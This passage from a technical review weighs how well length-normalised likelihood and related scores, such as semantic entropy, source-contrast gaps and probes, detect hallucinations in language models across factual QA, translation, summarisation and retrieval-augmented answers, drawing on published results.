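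This gives a minimum error rate but does not show that improbable answers are false. In the birthday example, the right date has the same low probability as the wrong ones, so likelihood cannot distinguish them. It can still help across questions, because the model's answers about obscure people have low probabilities and are nearly all wrong, while its answers about Einstein have high probabilities and are right. An AUC compares answers to many questions, so it can be high even if the score cannot separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

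Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiplied all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a factor slightly different from 1, then rescaled everything to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which this changes the average penalty equals $\delta$, apart from its sign. If $\delta$ were not close to zero, an adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty, and training should already have made it.

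A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns only one threshold. A detector would benefit from a model calibrated at every value. If such a model's confidence varied between questions, its less probable answers would have to be wrong more often.

Several of the theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to a detector. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. Its classifier is tested on random errors, which are probably easier to reject than the ones a model writes. The threshold applies to the probability of the whole response, so the theorem does not support dividing by length.

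Kalai and colleagues also use the bound to estimate how often a pretrained model should get arbitrary facts wrong, extending a result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because their share is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The exact bound subtracts a correction for sample size, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.12 for a million training examples and 0.015 for a hundred million.

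A program could avoid errors of this kind by looking up answers in a database and replying "I don't know" when it found none. It would have a large $\delta$, however, because its output would not match the distribution of the training text.

### True answers with low scores

A model can assign a high probability to a fact and still give a low probability to any one sentence that states it, because the probability is split among the possible wordings. The theorem about arbitrary facts avoids this problem by assuming that each fact can be written in only one way, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format but not for ordinary prose.

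Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, handles differences in wording, but it does not help with questions that have several correct answers. Asked for a prime number below 100, a model with perfect knowledge could divide its probability equally among all 25. Each would have a probability of 0.04, which looks like a guess, although the model would always be right. The theorem is also less informative here because, with 74 wrong answers from 1 to 99, the term $|V|/|E|$ lowers the bound by 0.34.

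Both problems produce false alarms. A system that abstains on low scores would withhold correct answers, but it would not let false ones through.

### False answers with high scores

A misconception common in the training text should have a high likelihood, because pretraining teaches the model to predict that text, including its mistakes. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and leave it outside their formal analysis. They note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Those that remain are a plausible source of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect.

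A familiar pattern can also make one wrong answer more probable. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", a question that may be rare in training text and may lead some models to a wrong answer. Many texts describe lead as heavy, so a model could confidently answer "lead" even though the weights are equal.

Familiar names may have the same effect. If a physicist's name usually appears next to the university where she taught, a model may give that university a high probability when someone asks where she studied. For an unknown physicist, it would have no such association and would spread its probability over more universities. A model could therefore give a wrong answer a higher probability when its training data included a little about the person than when it included nothing. This is a prediction from how pretraining works, and it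 leaves open how often such errors occur.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied confident errors on questions that a model can answer. They took general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers questions from his cleverer friend Alice in a test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions wrongly.

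For each of these new errors, Simhi and colleagues measured the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The largest was as confident in its errors as a smaller model from the same family, or slightly more confident.

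These errors recurred across the two versions more often than chance would explain. Simhi and colleagues used token probability to compare the confident errors from the child's version with those from Alice and Bob's. The overlap, as a share of all the confident errors from either version, was between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for errors picked at random.

The 10% to 40% figure covers only errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer, and the researchers deliberately left out misconceptions, so it is not the share of all hallucinations that are confident. The Alice and Bob version is also an odd test, because a wrong answer is a reasonable prediction of what a weaker student would write. That objection does not apply to the child's version. Correct answers still had higher confidence than errors overall, so the score kept some value for ranking answers even in these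 conditions.

### What the model can recognise afterwards

When a model rereads its answer, it can detect some errors that its token probabilities miss. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding and got 75.5% right. The average log-probability of the answer had an AUC of 0.76 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for the confidence the model stated when asked.

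The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. The model accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors and rarely rejected a right answer.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the log-probability could predict which of the wrong answers the model would reject. Its AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while stated confidence had an AUC of 0.74 on the same task. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, reached an AUC of at least 0.89 using only the activations at the line break after the answer.

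Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that determined the choice. With greedy decoding, the log-probability measures how strongly the model favoured the tokens it chose. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the finished choice and can rate it as wrong. Kumaran and colleagues compare the second-order case to a person who fails to recall a fact but recognises that a suggested answer is wrong.

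The log-probability is still useful under this explanation, since the most probable token can have a probability of 0.99 or 0.2, and an AUC of 0.76 reflects those differences. But the explanation suggests that asking the model to check its answer adds information that the likelihood lacks. A system could do this for answers that pass the threshold, though this requires another call to the model.

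In earlier work on the same model, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. When they copied this signal from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the model gave a lower confidence rating, although the question and answer had not changed. The signal also explained differences in stated confidence that the token log-probabilities did not.

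Stated confidence is not always a better detector. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities of the option letters had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, while numerical confidence ratings had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.68. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. However, multiple choice suits token probabilities because the answer is a single letter that can be written only one way.

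### Post-training and calibration

Companies rarely release a model straight after pretraining. They first train it on examples of good replies, which is called instruction tuning, and often use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. These stages, known as post-training, change the probabilities that the detector depends on.

Early findings on calibration were mixed. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities of the older models T5, BART and GPT-2 were badly calibrated on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, especially when the prompt included a few worked examples. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues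 reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration afterwards.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) broadly confirms that pattern in Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, tested on four sets of questions. It measures calibration over the meanings of sampled answers instead of their exact wording. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-training could make models overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning could also break calibration, but it made pretrained models underconfident.

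*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2. The pretrained version was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, and the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded.

Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence because maximising reward is a different objective from prediction. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. The best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that samples in those proportions earns an average of 0.52 points ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while a model that always writes the first answer earns 0.60. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 1, even though that answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

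*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that a reward can score a confident wrong guess the same as an abstention, and cites earlier evidence that training with such a reward worsens calibration and increases hallucination. Kalai and colleagues similarly criticise tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and propose changing the scoring.

Simhi and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Mistral was more confident in its errors than the pretrained one, so an operator who set a threshold on the pretrained model would have to set a new one after tuning. When the prompt had a child asking the TriviaQA questions, about 20% of the pretrained model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

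### Post-training and ranking

Overconfidence alone need not lower the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose post-training has the same effect as cubing each of a model's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. On questions with two possible answers, preferred answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would rise to 0.77, 0.93 and 0.999. This would make a well-calibrated model overconfident but leave the order unchanged.

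The order can change when the questions have different numbers of plausible answers. Suppose one question has two answers with probability 0.5 each, and another has one answer with probability 0.4 and sixty others with 0.01 each. The same sharpening leaves the first pair at 0.5 but raises the 0.4 to 0.999, so the less reliable answer now has the higher score. In the extreme case, post-training raises the probability of every chosen answer to almost 1, and the scores can no longer be used to rank the answers.

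After instruction tuning, a model's probabilities still seem to rank its answers usefully on multiple-choice questions. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found what its title states. The AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 in Kumaran's experiments also come from instruction-tuned models, but they do not show how well the same models ranked their answers before tuning.

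Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, make such a comparison, using pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on nine benchmarks. One of their baselines is the logit of the tokens that contain the exact answer. The table shows its AUC on four of the benchmarks and averaged over all nine. HotpotQA requires a model to combine facts, IMDB asks whether a film review is positive, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.

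| AUC of the answer's logit | Llama 3, pretrained | Llama 3, tuned | Mistral, pretrained | Mistral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| MNLI | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Average of nine | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Instruction tuning had mixed effects on confidence-based detection. Mistral's average rose by much more than Llama's fell, and both models improved greatly on the two sets of factual questions. Llama's average fell only because of MNLI, where the tuned model's wrong answers usually had higher logits than its right ones. Without MNLI, its average rises from 0.53 to 0.58. Minut and colleagues cite Llama's fall as a sign that tuning may lead to overconfidence. The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math* went further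 and reported that tuning hurt confidence-based detection, a general claim that the full results do not support.

Minut and colleagues' own detector, spilled energy, also uses the model's output logits. It compares a token's logit with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at the next step. They argue that the two should be equal in theory, and treat the difference as a sign of error. The detector's average AUC rose with tuning, from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama and from 0.74 to 0.77 for Mistral. It works much better when the system first locates the exact answer, because punctuation and the first words of sentences can cause false alarms.

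The logit results are only indirect evidence about normalised likelihood. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step changes both the baseline score and spilled energy but leaves every probability unchanged. Tuning could therefore shift the logits in a way that changes these AUCs without affecting the ranking by likelihood.

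## How well does it find text that departs from a supplied source?

Length-normalised likelihood has worked best in machine translation. When Guerreiro and colleagues compared ten ways of finding hallucinated translations, it did best among those that need no human reference translation. It has done less well on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, partly because a model can assign high likelihood to a sentence while making little use of the source.

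### Hallucinations in ordinary translation

Guerreiro and colleagues studied hallucinations that occur naturally, whereas earlier researchers had often provoked them by corrupting a model's input or training data. They trained a German-to-English model with 77 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They then removed badly matched pairs from the remaining third, which left 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

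Earlier estimates put the hallucination rate between 0.2% and 2%, too low to find many hallucinations by reading translations at random, so the researchers used the detectors to choose what to read. In general, they took the 250 translations that a detector scored worst and sampled another 250 from its worst 5,000. This produced 3,415 translations for professional translators to label.

The translators judged 2,048 of the translations correct and 1,073 wrong in ordinary ways, such as leaving out a phrase. The other 294 were hallucinations. In 118 of these, which the researchers call fully detached, the output had nothing to do with the source. For example, a German sentence about opening the windows and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly detached, where some of the output still matched the source, and 86 wrongly repeated words or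 phrases.

Normalised likelihood performed about as well as COMET, which compares each translation with a human one and so cannot check text that has no human translation. COMET-QE, a version that doesn't need one, detected less than half as many hallucinations. A test for repeated phrases produced no false positives but detected only 32 of the 86 repetitive outputs. Another test flagged translations where attention was concentrated on the end of the source sentence, a pattern researchers had often associated with hallucination, but almost all the translations it flagged were correct.

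Likelihood was better at finding fluent hallucinations than repetitive ones. It beat even COMET on strongly detached translations. COMET-QE was better than likelihood at finding repetition, probably because the model assigns a phrase high likelihood once it has started repeating it.

The labels are less certain for strong detachment than for full detachment. Two translators both labelled 400 of the translations, and their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45 for strong detachment and 0.89 for full detachment. A detector is unlikely to get a perfect score on strong detachment when experts disagree this much about the labels.

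### What the enriched sample does to the figures

Hallucinations make up 9% of the sample, more than four times the highest earlier estimate of their natural rate. Precision, the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations, falls as hallucinations become rarer, so it would probably be lower on ordinary text.

The AUC depends on which translations are in the sample, though not directly on how common hallucinations are. Correct translations were included here only if at least one detector gave them a suspicious score. Typical correct translations would be easier to tell apart from hallucinations, so the AUC on ordinary text could be higher. But the translators never saw hallucinations that all ten detectors scored as normal. The sample therefore probably contains too few fluent, confident hallucinations, which would make every detector look better than it is.

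### Rewriting a flagged translation

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried replacing suspect translations instead of withholding them. They had the model produce ten alternatives to each of 200 translations that likelihood had flagged, randomly switching off some of its internal units on each run. They then used COMET-QE to pick the best alternative. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. Picking by likelihood worked slightly less well.

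For a translation system, rewriting seems better than abstaining. Withholding all 200 would have lost the third that were already correct, and almost all of that third were still correct after rewriting. The results also suggest that most of these hallucinations were unstable, because a slightly altered version of the same model could usually translate the sentence. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair.

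### Source contribution and sentence similarity

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested other detectors on the same model and translations. One of them, ALTI, estimates how much the model relied on the source. It writes each layer's output as a sum of terms, one for each token of the source and of the translation so far, and measures how much each term contributes. Combining these measurements across layers gives each source token's share in a prediction. The detector adds up the source tokens' shares for each prediction and averages the totals over the translation, so a low score means the model was mostly continuing its own text.

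Two other detectors use separate models. LaBSE converts sentences in many languages into vectors and is trained to place translations of the same sentence close together. The score is the similarity between the source's vector and the translation's. XNLI uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Its score is the probability that the source implies the translation, multiplied by the probability that the translation implies the source.

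The table gives each detector's AUC and its precision at 90% recall. Dale and colleagues calculated this precision by setting the threshold so that the detector caught 90% of hallucinations, then measuring what share of the flagged translations were hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised likelihood | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
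| ALTI | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |

Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the data, compared with 294 in the original paper. Both papers list 1,367 faulty translations, so 29 must have moved from ordinary errors to hallucinations. Some translations had several labels, and Dale and colleagues say they kept only the most severe one, which probably explains the difference.

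Despite an AUC of 0.83, the likelihood detector has low precision in practice. To catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations, it has to flag about 2,100 of the 3,415 translations, and only 13.9% of those flagged are hallucinations. Flagging every translation would already give a precision of 9.5%. LaBSE needs to flag about 1,100 to catch the same share.

Strongly detached translations are the hard cases. Their likelihoods fall into two groups, one close to those of fully detached hallucinations and the other close to those of ordinary errors. Ordinary errors have likelihoods much like those of correct translations, so a threshold loose enough to catch the second group also flags a great many correct translations.

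The comparison may be somewhat biased against likelihood. The sample deliberately includes translations with the worst likelihoods, many of them correct. It was chosen without using LaBSE, ALTI or XNLI, so correct translations that those three methods would wrongly flag are included only by chance. But the sample also includes the hallucinations that are easiest to detect by likelihood, which could offset this bias.

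Dale and colleagues repeated the rewriting experiment on 200 sentences with worse original translations, of which 55% were hallucinations and only 20% were correct. Choosing among alternatives with COMET-QE raised the share of correct translations to 54%, and using LaBSE raised it to 56%. The hallucination rate again fell to between a third and two fifths of its original level. The 85% in the first experiment therefore depended partly on how many flagged translations were easy to repair.

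### Other languages

LaBSE's lead over likelihood disappeared when Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested more languages. *HalOmi* covered 18 translation directions, pairing English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and Spanish with Yoruba. The translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual model. After filtering, each direction had 144 to 197 labelled translations. This time the researchers also used LaBSE, ALTI and XNLI to select the suspicious translations.

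The measure was an extension of AUC that also tests whether a detector ranks full hallucinations as worse than partial ones. Averaged over the 18 directions, normalised likelihood scored 0.79, LaBSE 0.78, COMET-QE 0.75, ALTI 0.74 and XNLI 0.67. Detectors that rely on a separate model did much worse in languages with little training data, where XNLI fell almost to chance. Likelihood, which comes from the translation model itself, declined less. BLASER 2.0-QE, a newer quality estimator, was the exception among the separate models. It matched the best detectors in well-resourced languages and beat them in the others.

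Two English-to-Spanish translations show how likelihood can fail. "Kemet." is correctly left as "Kemet.", but its average log-probability is -2.76, worse than for many real hallucinations, presumably because the word is rare and the sentence very short. LaBSE gives this translation a perfect similarity of 1.00. In another sentence, the translation calls Newt Gingrich the former speaker of the "House of Representatives", although the English says only "House". The annotators marked the extra words as a partial hallucination, but the translation's average log-probability is high, at -0.39. Few readers would mind that addition, so some of the detector's misses are minor.

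Likelihood is also nearly useless for finding omissions, where it scored 0.56. A translation can leave out half of its source and still consist entirely of well-supported words. A variant of ALTI that measures how much the model used each source token scored 0.77.

The same experiments give a reason to distrust tests on artificial hallucinations. Dale and colleagues weakened the connection between the source and the output inside the model, which made it hallucinate more. ALTI scored 0.83 and likelihood 0.72 on the resulting translations, whereas likelihood scored higher on natural ones. ALTI measures the connection that the researchers had weakened, so it had an advantage it would not have in practice.

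### Summaries and retrieved documents

Early work on other tasks also linked uncertainty to unsupported text. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, had a model write sentences from Wikipedia tables. They ranked the sentences by mean token entropy and had people check the bottom, middle and top 5%. The tables fully supported 99.0% of the lowest-entropy sentences, 78.9% of the middle group and 41.3% of the highest-entropy sentences. However, only 46% of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, so readers could have spotted many of the bad ones without a detector. Xiao and Wang also studied image captions from four models and found that captions with high entropy at the verb were much more likely to describe an action that the picture did not show.

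The relationship between perplexity and human ratings can weaken when a model receives unfamiliar material. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it other kinds of text. People rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with perplexity using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.256 for summaries of BBC articles and 0.068 for summaries of chat conversations.

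Summaries of unfamiliar articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail, tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, even though a common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues got better results by also measuring how far the model's internal representations were from those of its training examples. Across all the datasets, the correlation with human ratings was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.415 for a simple combination of perplexity and distance. When a system withheld the summaries with the worst scores, the remaining ones were better with the combined score than with perplexity at almost every abstention rate.

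Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave three small open models five retrieved passages for each question and used perplexity to detect wrong answers. Across six sets of questions, the AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.57 to 0.71 for Mistral 7B and from 0.60 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the set that asked about things that do not exist, the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.62.

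Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also trained a small model to predict whether a passage would help the main model answer correctly, and used the highest passage score as a measure of confidence. Its average AUC was between 0.78 and 0.80 for each of the three models, compared with 0.58 to 0.73 for perplexity. This detector does not use the answer, so its success suggests that many errors came from poor retrieval, which perplexity often failed to reveal. However, the labels measure correctness, not faithfulness, so an answer that accurately repeats a misleading passage counts as wrong.

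Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that documents could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. They measured uncertainty by sampling ten answers per question and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. For Llama 2 7B on questions about mostly obscure subjects, uncertainty was 1.29 without a document, 0.34 with a relevant one and 1.11 with an irrelevant one. Uncertainty rose very slightly on questions where the irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, so the overall fall from 1.29 to 1.11 must come from questions where the answer changed. On those questions, the irrelevant document had apparently led the model to a different answer, which it gave with more confidence.

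Uncertainty also tended to fall when the model kept a wrong answer that the document contradicted, although it should have risen. The falls in average negative log-likelihood were not statistically significant, but several other measures, including semantic entropy, fell significantly with documents from ordinary search methods. Soudani and colleagues partly corrected the problem by lowering the uncertainty score when a separate checker found that the document supported the answer. With the best checker, this raised the AUC of the average negative log-likelihood on three sets of questions, from 0.65 to 0.70, from 0.68 to 0.72 and from 0.62 to 0.64.

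### Comparing likelihood with and without the source

Likelihood can stay high when a model ignores its source because the later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones, as with ChatGPT's invented dissertation title. In a translation from German, "helpful" is probable after "The staff were very friendly and", whatever the German sentence was about. Similarly, a summary can end with a plausible remark that isn't in the article.

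One remedy is to score the same text twice, with and without the source, and take the average difference:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid \text{source},\, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. A large gap means the source made the sentence much more probable, and a gap near zero means the model could have predicted the sentence just as well without the source. Three invented sentences show how the gap differs from ordinary likelihood, with probabilities given as geometric means per token.

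| Sentence | With the source | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and hard to guess | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| Unsupported stock phrase | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Supported and widely known | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Likelihood alone ranks the first sentence as the most suspicious, although the source supports it. The gap correctly ranks that sentence as the safest, but it also flags the third, because the source does little to raise the likelihood of a fact the model learned in training.

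Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested the gap on individual sentences from RAGTruth, a set of summaries, data descriptions and answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored the sentences. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the gap. None of these models had written the text, so perplexity measured how unlikely the text was under another model. The writing model's own likelihood might do better or worse.

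Evidence from translation, where the model scored its own output, supports this. For well-resourced languages in the HalOmi data, Dale and colleagues found that the difference between the two log-probabilities detected individual hallucinated words better than the ordinary log-probability did.

Dedicated checkers were still more accurate in Bouke's tests. MiniCheck is a model trained to check whether a document supports a claim, and the judge is a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to do the same. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

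| AUC for unsupported sentences | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 14B model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Bouke attributes the low figure for the gap on RAGBench mainly to answers that the scoring model could produce from memory, as in the third invented sentence. Cutting long documents to fit a length limit, which affected about a quarter of the RAGBench cases, may also have lowered the figure. The opposite failure occurs when a source makes an unsupported sentence more probable just by introducing its topic. For example, an article about a hospital makes any sentence about nurses more likely, including an invented one.

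The amount of text the average covers also matters. Scoring each RAGTruth sentence by its own gap gave an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.690 when every sentence received the gap of its whole answer. An answer's lowest sentence gap was better than averaging for detecting whether it contained any unsupported sentence (0.814 against 0.736). A system that checks summaries should therefore probably score them sentence by sentence.

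Scoring single tokens creates another difficulty. If a document names the singer Linda Davis, it may make "Linda" much more probable. But once the answer contains "Linda", the model may easily predict "Davis" even without the document, so the gap can be small even for a correct surname. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the model's internal states with and without the documents and accounting for evidence that earlier tokens have already carried into the answer. It reports substantially better detection of hallucinated tokens on two benchmarks.

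The gap takes little computation, but it does not clearly offer the best balance of computation and accuracy. Bouke estimates that, with the smallest scoring model, the gap takes 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, compared with about 20,000 billion for the judge. MiniCheck takes only 717 billion and is much more accurate. Adding the gap and related measures to MiniCheck or the judge did not improve either one on RAGTruth. The gap is more useful when no trained checker suits the language or subject. A developer can also use the gap to check output from a commercial model that does not return log-probabilities, since a different model can do the scoring.

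## How does it compare with other detectors on short factual questions?

People who ask a model for a date or a name rarely supply a document, so a detector has no source to check the answer against unless it finds one. On these questions, the likelihood of a single answer works better than you would expect from how little computation it takes. In the best-known comparison, from 2024, a method based on ten sampled answers did much better than a score built from token probabilities. In three comparisons from 2026, however, scores computed from one answer roughly matched or beat most methods that need five or ten more answers. Only trained probes beat likelihood fairly consistently, and they usually need labelled answers to similar questions.

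### How the other detectors work

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer changes when the model answers again. The system samples several answers to one question, and a second model compares them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The system adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates their entropy:

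$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the rescaled probability of group $c$. Farquhar and colleagues need to rescale because they use length-normalised likelihoods for the individual answers, and these do not behave like true probabilities. A discrete version of the method ignores token probabilities and counts the answers in each group. If seven of ten answers name Canberra and three name Sydney, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten name Canberra, it is zero, even if the answers are worded differently.

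The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, and some of the sampled answers were 1998 while others were 1 October 1998. The second model put these in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, also samples extra answers but compares each of them with the answer the user will see. One version splits that answer into sentences and uses a model trained to recognise contradictions to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts each sentence. It averages each sentence's probabilities over the samples, and the highest average becomes the score for the whole answer. Unlike semantic entropy, this score depends on which answer the user sees. If that answer is Sydney and nine out of ten samples are Canberra, SelfCheckGPT should flag it, while semantic entropy will be fairly low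 because the samples mostly agree.

With P(True), the model judges its own answer. The prompt lists several sampled answers, then the proposed one, and the model must say whether the proposed answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "true". Farquhar and colleagues also put up to 20 worked examples in the prompt, each with the correct verdict. A variant that takes less compute leaves out the samples and examples and has the model judge only the finished answer, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma 3. Stated confidence is simpler still, because the model writes a number, such as 85 out of 100, which the system uses as the score.

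To build a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer saves the model's internal activations at a chosen layer and token, then fits a small classifier that predicts the marks from the activations. Scoring a new answer takes very little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) removed the need for reference answers. They sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated the semantic entropy, and trained the classifier to predict whether it was high or low. The system needs the extra samples only during training.

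Unlike all of these methods, checking against retrieved evidence does not depend on the model's uncertainty. The system searches a database or the web for relevant passages, and a checker decides whether they support the answer. Kossen and colleagues note that this approach can also supply a correction, but can add considerable cost and delay and may be less effective for errors of reasoning. It seems a natural complement to likelihood, because a good passage can contradict a misconception that passes a likelihood threshold when the model repeats it with high probability.

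### The 2024 comparison

Farquhar and colleagues published the standard comparison in *Nature*. They tested six instruction-tuned models, which were Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia passages, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary arithmetic. This gives 30 combinations of task and model. They left out the passages that accompany some of the questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

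The models answered in single sentences averaging 96 characters. For each question, the researchers generated one answer at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, and marked it right or wrong. They then sampled ten more answers to calculate the entropies. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over normalised sequence probabilities, and 0.687 for a supervised classifier trained on the model's final activations.

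The AUC of 0.691 is for a baseline that averages the negative normalised log-likelihood over the ten samples. This baseline measures how uncertain the model is about the question and ignores which answer the user sees. The comparison did not include the normalised likelihood of a single answer. That score could have done worse, since Aichberger and colleagues found that on full sentences it was barely better than guessing, although the raw likelihood (G-NLL) slightly outperformed semantic entropy across their tests.

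Semantic entropy has an advantage when answers are full sentences, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. In one example, Llama 2 70B wrote three different sentences that all placed refineries and power plants in the industrial sector of construction. This variation counted as a sign of error under ordinary entropy but not under semantic entropy. One-word answers have less of this variation to remove.

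Farquhar and colleagues infer from their results that confabulations, meaning arbitrary errors, are a principal category of error. They argue that the supervised classifier could in principle detect consistent errors too, yet it did worse than a method that detects only arbitrary ones. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was simple and used only the final activations, and more recent probes do much better. Arbitrary errors may also make up a smaller share of errors now. Tan and colleagues found that they become much rarer as models grow, while consistent errors do not, which would reduce the advantage of any method based on sampling.

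The classifier performed worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from those it was tested on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

### Confidence in the first token

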